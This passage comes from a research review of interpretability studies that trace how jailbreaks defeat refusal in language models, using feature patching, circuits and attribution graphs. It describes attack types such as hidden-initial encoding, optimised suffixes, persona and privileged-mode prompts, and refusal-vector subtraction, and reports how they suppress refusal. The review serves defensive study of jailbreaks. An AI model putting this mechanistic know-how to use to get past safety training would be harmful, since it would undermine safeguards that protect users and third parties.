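The team suggests that such words act on the refusal features much as suppressing the harm features does. A simpler explanation is that little was left to suppress. The team also did not restore the refusal features during an attack to see whether the model would refuse again. For both kinds of jailbreak, the evidence therefore shows that these features weaken, but not that their weakening causes the model to answer.

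### LOCA, one patch at a time

Kumar and Ahuja run that missing test for individual prompts. Their method, LOCA (from "local" and "causal"), starts with a jailbreak that the model answered and the plain request that it refused, and works in one layer at a time:

1. Match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the plain request.
2. Score every combination of token and feature by how much patching it should reduce the KL divergence between the refused run's first-token probabilities and the jailbroken run's.
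3. Make the patch with the best score.
4. Run the model again from the patched activations and recalculate all the scores.
5. Repeat until the model's first token is the one that began the refusal, or until a limit is reached.

A jailbreak of 400 tokens and an autoencoder with 100,000 features give 40 million possible patches, so LOCA estimates their effects with a form of attribution patching. The score for token i and direction v is:

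score = (∇KL · v) × [(h_o − h_j) · v]

The first factor is the derivative, the change in KL divergence per unit of movement along v. The second is how far the patch would move the activation. If the derivative is 0.8 and the difference is −1.5, as in the earlier example, the score is 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2, so the patch should reduce the divergence by 1.2.

A feature can differ greatly between the runs without affecting the output. OpenAI researchers give this as a reason to prefer attribution when searching for features behind unwanted behaviour.

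#### Why the scores need recalculating

Suppose feature A differs by −1.5 between the runs and has a derivative of 0.8, so its score is −1.2. Feature B, at the same token, has a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to A's, and it differs between the runs only because of that overlap. B's difference is 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2 and its derivative is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so its score is about −0.77. An unrelated feature, C, scores −0.5.

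Patching A also removes the whole difference along B, so patching B next would do nothing. LOCA recalculates the scores after patching A, so B scores 0 and LOCA chooses C. A method that ranks the features only once would still patch B second.

Features at different tokens can also overlap if later layers use them for the same purpose. Patching the first feature then leaves the difference along the second unchanged, but shrinks the derivative of the output with respect to the second.

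### How many patches it takes

Kumar and Ahuja took their jailbreaks from a dataset by Kirch and colleagues that covers 35 methods. They kept the jailbreaks that succeeded where the plain request had failed, and allowed up to 20 patches per layer.

| Model | Eligible jailbreaks | Where LOCA generally restored refusal | Average patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 225 | Early layers, reaching 100% at layer 7 | 6–8 |
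| Gemma-3-27B | 438, of which 140 tested | Layer 36 onwards | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 334 | Layer 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 222 | Layer 22 | 10 |

These sample sizes come from the paper's text, but the caption of its main results chart gives 50 jailbreaks. The averages count each failure as 20 patches, and "refusal" means only that the first token matched.

The evidence is strongest for Llama, because patches in its early layers come before most of the model's computation. In Gemma-3 and Qwen, LOCA succeeded reliably only in much deeper layers, where restoring refusal is weaker evidence of where the jailbreak's effect began.

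Six patches is very few compared with steering, which typically changes every token of the prompt. But the comparison somewhat favors LOCA, because a steering vector is the same for every prompt, whereas LOCA selects each patch for one prompt from tens of millions of candidates, guided by the target output. A search that large might find changes that restore refusal but have little to do with how the jailbreak worked. Every patch has to move a feature to a value from the refused run, which limits this risk by ruling out arbitrary pushes towards refusal. However, random token matching works about as well, so those values need not come from any particular part of the request. A useful control would be to take them from an unrelated harmless prompt.

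#### The comparison with earlier methods

Kumar and Ahuja adapted the scoring methods of Lee and colleagues and Yeo and colleagues to the same task, for which neither method was designed. Both generally failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches. The two teams originally changed each chosen feature at every prompt token, whereas each patch here changed a feature at a single token. The result is a good reason not to use their scores for this task, but it doesn't show that the teams had found the wrong features.

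Kumar and Ahuja tested two reduced versions of LOCA on Gemma-2 to find out what made the difference. One averaged the gradient over all tokens and ranked the patches once. The other used a separate gradient for each token but also ranked only once. The full method beat both on every measure, so recalculating the scores helps. The full method is also slower, taking about 7 seconds for 20 patches compared with under 2 for the earlier methods.

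### Where the patches fall

In layer 3 of Llama, LOCA mostly selected tokens in the user's message, which includes both the jailbreak's wrapper and the request. In layer 7 it did not strongly favor either the message or the template tokens after it. By layer 15 it mostly selected template tokens. Gemma-2 followed a similar pattern.

In layer 7, the choices are split evenly between message tokens and the template tokens that follow them. Each template token is therefore far more likely to be chosen than each message token, because the template has only a handful of tokens after the message and a jailbreak can have hundreds.

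LOCA also shifted from selecting both words and punctuation in the early layers to selecting almost only punctuation in the middle layers. This is partly because Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation, but the message tokens that LOCA still selected in the middle layers also tended to be punctuation marks. This fits the map by Hu and colleagues, in which patching worked best at the question mark after the harmful word.

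### One jailbreak explained at two depths

As a case study, Kumar and Ahuja applied LOCA to a jailbreak that got Llama to explain how to acquire firearms illegally. The prompt, which came from an automated search, tells the model that it is running in a privileged mode.

In layer 11, two patches were enough to reduce the KL divergence to 0.04. The first, at the template token that names the assistant as the next speaker, strengthened a feature that is active at that token after harmful requests, and left a divergence of 0.77. The second, at a punctuation mark in the message, weakened a feature associated with requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the jailbreak had suppressed a signal for harmful requests and made the prompt resemble a harmless programming task.

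That is a satisfying story. The one from layer 3 is harder to follow:

| Patch | Token | Change along the feature | Text that activates the feature | KL divergence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Part of a word about making up information | −0.79 | Generic text with no clear pattern | 4.03 |
| 2 | Template token naming the assistant | −0.39 | Newsletters, website cookies and logins | 2.71 |
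| 3 | Punctuation mark in the message | −0.87 | Full stops in text about chemical companies | 0.99 |
| 4 | An earlier full stop | −1.20 | The same feature as in patch 3 | 0.77 |
| 5 | Template token ending the user's turn | +0.70 | The same token after harmless questions | 0.40 |

Kumar and Ahuja take the first patch as evidence that the model considered it harmless to make up the information, which is a lot to infer from a feature with no clear pattern. They read the next patches as weakening harmless concepts, in line with the layer-11 result. The fifth patch, however, strengthens a feature associated with harmless questions, and the model refuses. They say they probably misinterpreted this feature.

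The last patch changed the first token, which makes it look more important than it was. It lowered the divergence by 0.37, compared with 1.72 for the third patch. Still, it moved the model towards refusal, the opposite of what we would expect from its label.

The token positions agree more across the two layers than the feature labels do. In both layers, LOCA chose the template token that names the assistant, and the punctuation mark in patch 3 is the same one it chose in layer 11. This is some evidence that the jailbreak's effect passes through those two tokens, whatever the features there represent.

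### Whether the smallest set is unique

The two explanations don't contradict each other, since the changes in layer 3 could lead to the ones in layer 11. But even within one layer, LOCA may not find the smallest set, because it always picks the patch that helps most at that step. Suppose the model refuses once the divergence has fallen by 10. Patching feature A alone would lower it by 6, and patching B or C alone would lower it by 5. B and C don't overlap, but half of A's effect overlaps with B's and the other half with C's. LOCA patches A first, which lowers the divergence by 6. Adding B brings the total reduction to 8, and adding C brings it to 10. LOCA therefore uses three patches, though B and C would have been enough, because it doesn't check whether earlier patches are still needed.

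Several equally small sets of feature changes may explain the same jailbreak. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that features with similar directions tend to be about equally effective for steering, so a chosen feature may have close substitutes. If a model has two redundant routes to refusal, restoring either one could be enough to make the model refuse, and LOCA would report whichever scored better.

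The features in an explanation, and a count such as "six changes", depend on the autoencoder as well as the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that features from a larger autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. One change in the larger autoencoder might therefore count as three in the smaller one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that features also vary between training runs.

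LOCA also tests causation in only one direction, by finding changes that are sufficient to restore refusal under a given jailbreak. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* searches in the other direction, for features whose removal makes a model comply with a harmful prompt that contains no jailbreak. The two searches could return different features for the same request, particularly if inactive backup features take over when others are removed.

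An explanation for a single prompt can still be useful, since there is some evidence that the relevant features vary from prompt to prompt. *From Concept-Aligned Tokens to Vulnerable Features* (Das, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found that feature groups linked to harmful replies in Gemma-2-2B had much weaker effects on harmless rewrites of the same prompts. But a LOCA result is better read as one possible explanation of a jailbreak than as the only one.

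### What the feature labels describe

A label based on the text that activates a feature describes what the feature detects, which may differ from how it affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two Gemma-2 models on both. Features in the first half of the layers tended to match the words that activated them but had almost no direct influence on the words the model produced. In the last third of the layers, the pattern was reversed, and few features scored high on both. For the layer-3 patches in the case study, the labels are therefore probably a fair guide to what was in the prompt but a poor guide to how the patch would affect the reply.

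Features can also have effects that a list of words wouldn't reveal. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes features that change which positions attention heads attend to but don't correspond to any recognisable input or output word. The feature in the fifth patch might be one of these, because it is on a template token that later positions can attend to, but nobody has tested this.

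A feature may also have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used three autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, removed the same feature in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the output logits. Of 239 features involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, only 3 pushed the logits in a consistent direction. Among features linked to facts about cities and countries, 25 of the 10,632 with enough data did so. These were not refusal features, but if they are typical, a feature that is active on harmless questions in ordinary chats could well favour refusal in a partly patched jailbreak.

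The labels can also mislead because they describe when the encoder activates a feature, whereas LOCA changes the activation's component along the feature's decoder direction. If features A and B have decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, then lowering B by 1 lowers the component along A by 0.8, even if the encoder never activated A in either run. LOCA could then select A, and the researcher would read a label for a concept that was absent from both prompts.

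Better autoencoders would help with some of this. Kumar and Ahuja found Llama much easier to interpret than Gemma-2, and suspect that this is because the Llama autoencoder's training data included chats while the Gemma-2 one was trained on a base model. Yeo and colleagues measured a similar effect in Gemma, where extra training on chats raised the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the autoencoder's reproduction of it from 0.86 to 0.98. They advise confirming that a feature has a causal effect before interpreting it, as LOCA does.

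### What a first-token match leaves out

LOCA targets only the first token of the refusal, and a harmful answer can still follow that token. When Kumar and Ahuja checked full replies on Llama, LOCA left fewer successful attacks than the earlier methods at every layer, but they generated those replies after all 20 patches. Their main figure of six to eight patches is the number needed to change the first token, and they did not grade full replies after that few patches.

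The choice of target may also affect which features the search finds. When Yeo and colleagues used attribution patching on the first token alone, without restricting it to features near the refusal direction, the top features in Gemma often concerned creativity or programming syntax. Changing those features had little effect on whether the model gave harmful answers, and the team dismissed them as irrelevant. One of the two features in Kumar and Ahuja's layer-11 explanation also concerns programming. Their patch, however, brought the first token's probabilities almost exactly back to those of the refused run. The patch therefore clearly affects how the reply starts, but its effect on the rest of the answer is unknown.

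## Tracing connections between components with circuits and attribution graphs

Replacing a few features, heads or MLPs can show which ones a jailbreak's effect passes through, but not how they affect one another. Two components may both affect refusal without one acting through the other, so tracing a route also requires evidence about the connections, or edges, between them. Path patching tests these edges one at a time. Chowdhury and colleagues looked for such connections under a roleplay wrapper and found no clear dependence.

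### Scoring the edges

An edge runs from the output of one component to the input of a later one. Every component adds to the residual stream and later components read from it, so a model has far more edges than components. Each attention head also has three inputs, called queries, keys and values. Edges into the queries or keys can change how much attention the head gives each position, and edges into the values change the information it copies.

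Edge attribution estimates the effect of every edge without testing each one separately. Like attribution patching, it multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but it takes the two from different places:

score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · ḡ(v)

Here u and u′ are the earlier component's outputs in the two runs. ḡ(v) is the gradient of the output score with respect to the later component's *input*, averaged over several points between the runs, as in integrated gradients.

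Suppose u changes from (1, 0) to (3, 1), a difference of (2, 1). The gradient at v's input is (0.8, −0.4) a quarter of the way between the runs and (0.2, −0.4) three-quarters of the way. Their average, (0.5, −0.4), gives the edge from u to v a score of 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.4) = 0.6. The earlier point alone would give 1.2, and the later point 0. If u's only other receiver has an average gradient of (0.1, 0.3), the edge to it has a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to u's total estimated effect of 1.1, so the method divides a component's effect among its receivers.

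### From edges to a circuit

To build a circuit, a researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges and drops any that do not lie on a complete path to the output. The scores are only estimates, so the researcher then runs the model with the circuit intact and every other edge held at its value from the unedited run. Faithfulness is the share of the effect that remains:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

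Here m is the output score, M is the whole model, C is the circuit and ∅ is the case where no edge carries the change. Suppose the score is −3 in the unedited run and +5 in the edited run. If the circuit alone brings it to +3.8, faithfulness is (3.8 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.85.

### A refusal vector followed through whole replies

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used this method to trace the effects of a refusal direction through three models. Adding the direction made the models refuse nearly all of 100 harmless requests. Subtracting it raised the rate of unsafe replies to 100 harmful requests from at most 4% to between 80% and 85%.

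The study perturbs the model with a steering vector rather than a jailbreak prompt, so it covers only the later half of the path, from a changed refusal direction in a middle layer to the reply. It doesn't cover how a prompt changes that direction.

Most circuit studies score a single output token, but Cheng and colleagues extended the method to whole replies. They let the steered model write a reply and fed that reply back in. At each position, they compared the next token the model would choose with and without steering. The score is the logit of the steered choice minus the logit of the unsteered one. They skipped positions where the two choices agreed and averaged the edge scores over the rest. They repeated the procedure on replies the unsteered model wrote.

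In Gemma-2-2B, this left about 40,000 of roughly 154,000 positions, or more than 100 per reply. A model can usually refuse in a few words, so many of these positions probably concern wording or content rather than the choice between refusing and answering. The resulting circuit represents the whole reply better than a first-token circuit would but is less specific to refusal.

The table shows how many edges are needed to recover 85% of the steering effect. It counts only edges from the steered layer onwards, since steering doesn't affect earlier layers.

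| Model | All edges | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

These are small shares, but 13,500 edges are still too many for anyone to read as an explanation. The circuits narrow down where the effect travels but don't give a sequence of steps.

As a control, the team built random circuits of twice the size in Gemma and Llama, which recovered less than 10% of the effect. This is a weak test because randomly chosen edges rarely form a connected route. If a circuit keeps a random 20% of edges, a three-edge route has only a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of remaining intact. A more convincing test used the edges outside each circuit, about 90% of the total. They recovered almost none of the effect, which is good evidence against a complete backup route elsewhere.

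#### Different vectors, similar circuits

Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors for Gemma and Llama by gradient descent. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 between pairs. But their circuits shared about 90% or more of their edges, and a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another.

This suggests that later layers convert quite different pushes into the same change in behaviour. However, the vectors are not fully independent, because the team used the original difference-in-means vector to steer the model into producing compliant replies to harmful requests, which served as training data. The team also tested no vector for an unrelated concept, so some of the shared edges might carry any strong push from that layer to the output.

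#### What attention contributes

Almost none of the highest-scoring edges led into queries or keys. About half led into MLPs, and most of the others led into attention values or directly to the output. To check this, the team held different parts of the computation at their unsteered values, or removed the vector's direct contribution to them, while the models wrote their replies. The table shows how much steering success fell on average across the three models and both kinds of request.

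| Intervention | Average loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Hold all attention weights fixed | 8.83 |
| Hold all attention values fixed | 64.00 |
| Remove the vector's direct contribution to attention values | 47.00 |
| Remove the vector's direct contribution to MLP inputs | 45.17 |

Holding the attention weights fixed lowered scores by 3 to 15 points in the six individual tests. The vector therefore works mainly by changing what the heads copy, and hardly at all by changing which tokens they attend to.

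The team could also calculate what each head writes in direct response to the vector. Only the size of this contribution varies between prompts. In Gemma, one head in layer 16 turned all three vectors into a signal for words such as "prohibition". A head in layer 17 did roughly the opposite and removed harm-related concepts during steering, so some components in the circuit work against the overall effect.

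The attention result may not carry over to jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues found that optimised suffixes redirect attention upstream. In the steering experiments, the team also added the same vector at every token, which makes a change in attention less likely. Suppose a head gives two positions attention scores of 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into weights of 73% and 27%. If the vector shifts both keys equally, the scores might become 5 and 4, but the weights stay the same. The shifts don't cancel exactly because of normalisation, and the vector can still affect attention through the queries. But a jailbreak changes some tokens' activations much more than others', so its effects on the keys need not cancel at all.

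### How an attribution graph is built

Attribution graphs use features as nodes instead of whole heads and MLPs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at Anthropic build one for a single prompt and a single output token:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose features imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.
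2. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and normalisation factors.
3. Build a replacement model for that prompt, with features in place of the MLPs and the recorded values held fixed. Add error nodes that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce.
4. Calculate the edges between the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the output.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little, and group similar features by hand.

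With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t is:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the first feature's activation and w(s → t) is the strength of its connection to the second. Suppose a weapons feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a harmful-request feature, so its edge is +2. A cookery feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of −0.2 adds −0.6, and an error node adds 0.3. The harmful-request feature becomes active if the total input, 1.7, exceeds its threshold.

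The replacement model reproduces the original output exactly, but only because error nodes correct every discrepancy. Without these corrections and the fixed attention, the best transcoder for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even an exact match doesn't guarantee that both models use the same mechanism. Pruning the graph loses more detail, typically removing nine-tenths of its nodes and a fifth of the behaviour it explains.

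An attribution graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing features in the original model. The procedure fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer automatically agrees with the graph and doesn't independently confirm it. A change in the model's reply is much better evidence that the graph is correct.

### One jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One case study is an attack that hides the word "bomb" in the initials of a harmless phrase and asks how to make a bomb. The attack only partly works. The model writes the word, gives one sentence of dangerous information, and then refuses to continue.

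For comparison, the team graphed how the model refuses a plain request. Features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for dangerous weapon requests and then for harmful requests in general, which promote "I", the usual first word of the model's refusals.

#### Late recognition of harm

In the jailbroken run, the graph for the first word shows separate paths that each extract one initial and promote the matching letter. The paths meet only at the output. According to the graph, no internal feature represents the complete word before the model writes it, so nothing activates the features that would lead to a refusal. The output probabilities imply about a 10% chance of misspelling the word, which fits this account.

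Once the word is in the reply, the model can process it like any other text, but it still doesn't refuse. General bomb features are active at that point, but bomb-making features are not. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the attention heads have failed to combine the subject with the request for instructions. They tested this by strongly activating one of the bomb-making features at the word. Harmful-request features then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Activating general bomb features at a range of strengths raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to 6%, but never made it the most likely outcome.

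This comparison is the best evidence in the case study because it distinguishes two closely related concepts by their effect on the reply. However, the team set the bomb-making feature to ten times the level it reached later in the original reply, so the test shows that the feature can trigger a refusal, but not that its normal activation would have been enough.

#### Pressure to finish the sentence

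The model then restates the request in its own words, and the bomb-making features reach about 80% of their level in the plain request, but the harmful sentence continues. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes this partly to features that push the model to keep its grammar and meaning consistent until the sentence ends.

The paper's evidence for this is less direct. The team examined how likely different continuations were as the sentence progressed. Just after the restated request, the model had about a 5% chance of breaking off to refuse. Slightly later, about 30% of continuations avoided giving specifics. Once the model had named one ingredient, it nearly always continued the list until the end of the clause or sentence. These figures fit a pressure towards grammatical consistency, but they would look much the same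 if the model had simply learned that refusals begin new sentences.

An intervention provides evidence that the sentence boundary matters. In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence combine with harmful-request features to promote "However", the first word of the eventual refusal. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and kept the attention weights fixed, the model mostly refused directly, without "However". When they set the same features to zero but let attention change, the model continued to comply.

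In the fixed-attention test, the features appear to affect only the wording of the refusal. When attention can change, they also help start the refusal by changing which positions later heads attend to. Lindsey and colleagues therefore conclude that the key mechanism does not appear in their graphs, which hold attention fixed. The bomb-making test also produced a refusal only when attention could change. Attention weights therefore matter to the result in this jailbreak, unlike in the steering experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

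The steps in the explanation have quite different levels of support:

| Step | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The model writes the hidden word without representing it first | Graph and occasional misspellings |
| The word alone does not activate the bomb-making features | Feature activations |
| Activating a bomb-making feature can trigger refusal | Intervention |
| The model tends to finish the harmful sentence | Output probabilities |
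| New-sentence features help the refusal begin | Intervention with attention free to change |

#### How far the case generalises

This example covers one prompt on one model, and Lindsey and colleagues expect other jailbreaks to use other mechanisms. They say their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from those successes. Even in these cases, they think the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

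The refusal part of the account has somewhat broader support. Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. Features for specific dangers feed into general harmful-request features, which feed into refusal features deeper in the model. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. The team suggests that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general refusal response. If so, an encoding attack could succeed by keeping the specific harm features inactive when the model would normally refuse.

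Outside researchers can now make attribution graphs for open models with the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Anthropic estimates that reading a graph takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words, and many jailbreaks are much longer. *ADAG* (2026) groups and describes features automatically, using questions about state capitals as its test case.

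### Comparing graphs across 30 attacks

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern across many attacks. They ran 30 attack prompts and 30 paired clean prompts on Llama-2-7B-Chat and compared the resulting graphs, though only four of the attacks succeeded.

They measured how much each attack changed the strongest paths in the clean graph. A path's strength is the product of its edge weights, and the change is:

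R = |attack strength − clean strength| / clean strength

If a path's edges are 2, 0.5 and 3 in the clean graph, its strength is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. If they are 1, 0.5 and 2 under attack, its strength is 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 1, so R = 2/3. Wagle and colleagues averaged R over the 20 strongest paths. The average correlated with attack success (r = 0.461, p = 0.010), while three measures based on counting matched, suppressed or new features did not correlate significantly. The team infers that successful jailbreaks reroute the model's computation around its safety mechanisms.

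The comparison cannot support that conclusion because the clean prompts are benign requests, such as one about cooking techniques. The prompts in each pair differ in topic, wording and harmfulness, as well as in whether they contain an attack. A large change in the paths may only reflect the change in topic. To isolate the jailbreak's effect, the team would have needed a run in which the model refused the same harmful request, or a failed attack using that request.

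#### How fragile the correlation is

All four successes came from prompts that move from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Among the 11 such prompts, a threshold of 0.8 on the path measure separates successes from failures perfectly. However, Wagle and colleagues chose that threshold after seeing the results and note that the pattern needs replication.

It is also unclear whether all four replies were harmful. The team generated only ten tokens per reply in the main experiment. The "success" with the largest path change, 1.49, opens by describing the model as a responsible and ethical AI, which often leads into a refusal. Wagle and colleagues report that it goes on to technical content, which is not necessarily harmful. Counting this reply as a failure would lower the correlation to about 0.32, with a p-value of about 0.09.

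The graphs leave out much of what a jailbreak could change. They cover only layers 0 to 5 of 32, and their edges connect only features at the same token position, so they omit the information that attention moves from the request or the attack to the position where the reply begins.

When the team extended the graphs to layer 15, the correlation fell to 0.213 (p = 0.258). They blame poor transcoders in layer 3 and layers 5 to 10. But the main analysis also includes layers 3 and 5, where the transcoders explain only 21% and 44% of the variance. Every edge joins neighbouring layers, so any path from layer 0 to layer 5 includes both. For individual prompt pairs, the path measures from the shallow and deep graphs were essentially uncorrelated (−0.059).

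Error nodes hide this problem. The replacement model's output distribution was almost identical to the original's when error nodes were included (KL divergence of 0.0014), but the divergence rose to 46.96 without them. Wagle and colleagues treat this difference as proof that error nodes are necessary, but it also means the features alone reproduce the model's computation very badly.

#### Interventions that did not restore refusal

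For each successful attack, Wagle and colleagues zeroed the three new features with the highest activations. None of the four interventions restored refusal. The team suggests that the attacks spread their effects over many features, so other features compensate for the zeroed ones.

That explanation doesn't fit one of the four attacks, which had only three new features. The intervention should have removed them all, but the attack still succeeded. A simpler possibility is that these features never mattered much. The team chose them by activation, not by their effect on the output, and acknowledges that the two can differ. The intervention also didn't test the main hypothesis, because it removed features the attack had added but didn't restore the paths the attack had changed.

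#### The 500-pair appendix

An appendix applies the method to 500 more pairs, in which the clean and attack prompts are on unrelated topics. The path measure was exactly zero for every pair, including the 42 in which the attack succeeded.

According to Wagle and colleagues, the clean and attack graphs had almost no matching nodes, so there were no shared paths to compare. But the printed formula gives 1 when a clean path disappears, because the path's strength falls to zero. The software apparently returned 0 instead, which would normally mean that nothing had changed, even though the two computations had so little in common.

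A separate measure of how much the graphs differed ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 across all 500 pairs, close to its maximum of 1. This shows how strongly a change of topic alone can affect the comparison. Wagle and colleagues conclude that the method applies only when the attack starts from the same topic as the clean prompt, so the 42 additional successes cannot confirm or contradict the correlation from the original four.

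## From the first token to a harmful answer

In their main experiment, Wagle and colleagues generated only ten tokens of each reply. Many patching experiments measure only the first token, and Kumar and Ahuja stop patching as soon as that token matches the refusal. The opening of a reply often doesn't predict whether the finished answer contains harmful content, which is what matters in practice.

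### What a patched model can write

Suppose a researcher applies the same kind of patch to 100 jailbroken runs, all of which originally produced harmful answers. These invented results include six kinds of reply:

| Reply after the patch | Number | Opens with a refusal | Contains harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses throughout | 40 | Yes | No |
| Gives the harmful answer | 20 | No | Yes |
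| Agrees, but gives only vague or useless information | 10 | No | No |
| Breaks down into repeated or meaningless text | 10 | No | No |
| Refuses, then gives the harmful answer anyway | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Agrees, then refuses before giving harmful content | 5 | No | No |

By a first-token measure, the patch restored refusal in 55 runs. Searching the whole reply for refusal phrases gives 60, because it also catches the five late refusals. A judge of harmful content would find 35 harmful replies, so by that measure the patch stopped 65 jailbreaks. The model refused in only 45 of those 65 runs. In the other 20, it gave a useless answer or broke down.

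Those 20 replies count as successes if the aim is to keep harmful content from the user, but they are not evidence that the patched activation carries a refusal signal, since damaging the model could also prevent a harmful answer. Yin and colleagues removed at most 3% of attention heads when generating replies, because removing more can make the text collapse. They classified every reply as either a refusal or a harmful answer and did not analyse ambiguous answers or false refusals.

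Phrase searches can miss refusals too. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled a reasoning model's replies to 50 harmful requests. A phrase search detected only 36% of the refusals, though it never labelled an answer as a refusal. A safety classifier correctly identified 84% of the refusals and 88% of the answers.

Some experiments described as studies of harmful answers do not measure those answers. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) copied activations from harmless requests into matched harmful ones and measured the change in next-token probabilities. Patching late layers, mainly their MLPs, shifted the probabilities most towards those of the harmless run. They conclude that failures in late MLPs cause harmful generation, but their patching experiments included no jailbreaks and no grading of answers.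 In one example, patching a late layer changed the most likely next token from "calor" to "shelter". They interpret this as bypassing the model's safeguards, though neither word is a sign of refusal or compliance.

### Two attention heads under seven kinds of jailbreak

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked activations through whole replies. They tested seven kinds of jailbreak on Llama-2 (7B and 13B), Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-1.5 (7B and 13B), which is fine-tuned from Llama. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the reply gave a concrete, usable solution to the harmful request, and they checked an automated judge's decisions by hand.

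Probes trained to distinguish harmful requests from harmless rewrites approached 99% accuracy in Llama-2-7B after about layer 10. They classified most jailbreaks as harmless in the first ten layers, though they are less reliable there. In later layers, the results varied by attack. For example, the probes still classified nested fiction as harmless at the end of the model, but they classified prompts refined by a second language model as harmful.

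#### How they chose the heads

The team scored each component by how much its output directly favours a refusing word over an agreeing one. For Llama-2-7B, the words were "Sorry" and "Sure":

score = o · u(Sorry) − o · u(Sure)

Here o is the vector that the component adds to the residual stream, and u is the direction that raises a word's logit. If a head adds 1.5 to the logit for "Sorry" and 0.3 to the logit for "Sure", its score is 1.2.

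Head 14 in layer 21, which the team called the refusal head, contributed most to refusal on harmful requests. Head 4 in layer 26, the affirmation head, contributed most to agreement on harmless ones. The team scaled the scores so that the refusal head averages 1 on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head averages 1 on harmless requests. The table gives the scaled scores for Llama-2-7B and the success rate of each kind of attack.

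| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | −0.0760 | 1.0000 | – |
| Plain harmful request | 1.0000 | −0.0241 | 0% |
| Optimised suffix | 0.9997 | 0.9819 | 24% |
| Wording refined by a second model | 0.9997 | 0.9810 | 30% |
| Persona prompt found by evolutionary search | 0.7573 | 0.0202 | 23% |
| Encrypted request in a coding task | 0.4816 | 1.0001 | 37% |
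| Request rewritten and nested in another task | 0.3816 | 1.0001 | 41% |
| Automatically varied jailbreak template | 0.2817 | 0.0702 | 26% |
| Nested fiction | 0.0997 | 1.0003 | 36% |

In Llama-2-7B, every attack clearly changed at least one of the two heads, but not always the same one. The table does not support He and colleagues' conclusion that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmation components. Optimised suffixes and refined wording left the refusal head almost exactly at its normal level, as the paper acknowledges for suffixes, and the persona attack raised the affirmation head by only 0.04. In Vicuna-7B, four of the seven attacks left the refusal head at 0.98 or higher.

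The averages may also include failed attacks. About three-quarters of the optimised suffixes failed on Llama-2-7B, so a highly active refusal head would be less surprising in an average over all attempts than in one over only successful jailbreaks.

The heads also don't reliably predict which attacks will work. A prompt's combined value, which is its affirmation value minus its refusal value, measures how far it favours agreement. In Llama-2-7B, the three kinds of attack with the highest combined values succeeded most often (36% to 41%, compared with 23% to 30% for the others). But in Vicuna-7B, the three kinds with the lowest combined values succeeded most often (58% to 68%, compared with 44% to 56% for the others).

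#### Contributions and correlations

The paper labels the contribution scores "causal effects", but the team calculated them without changing any component. Each score covers only a component's direct push towards two words, not its effects through later layers. This omission partly explains why the highest-scoring components are late in the model.

Nor does the score reveal what would happen without the component, since later components may make up for much of the loss.

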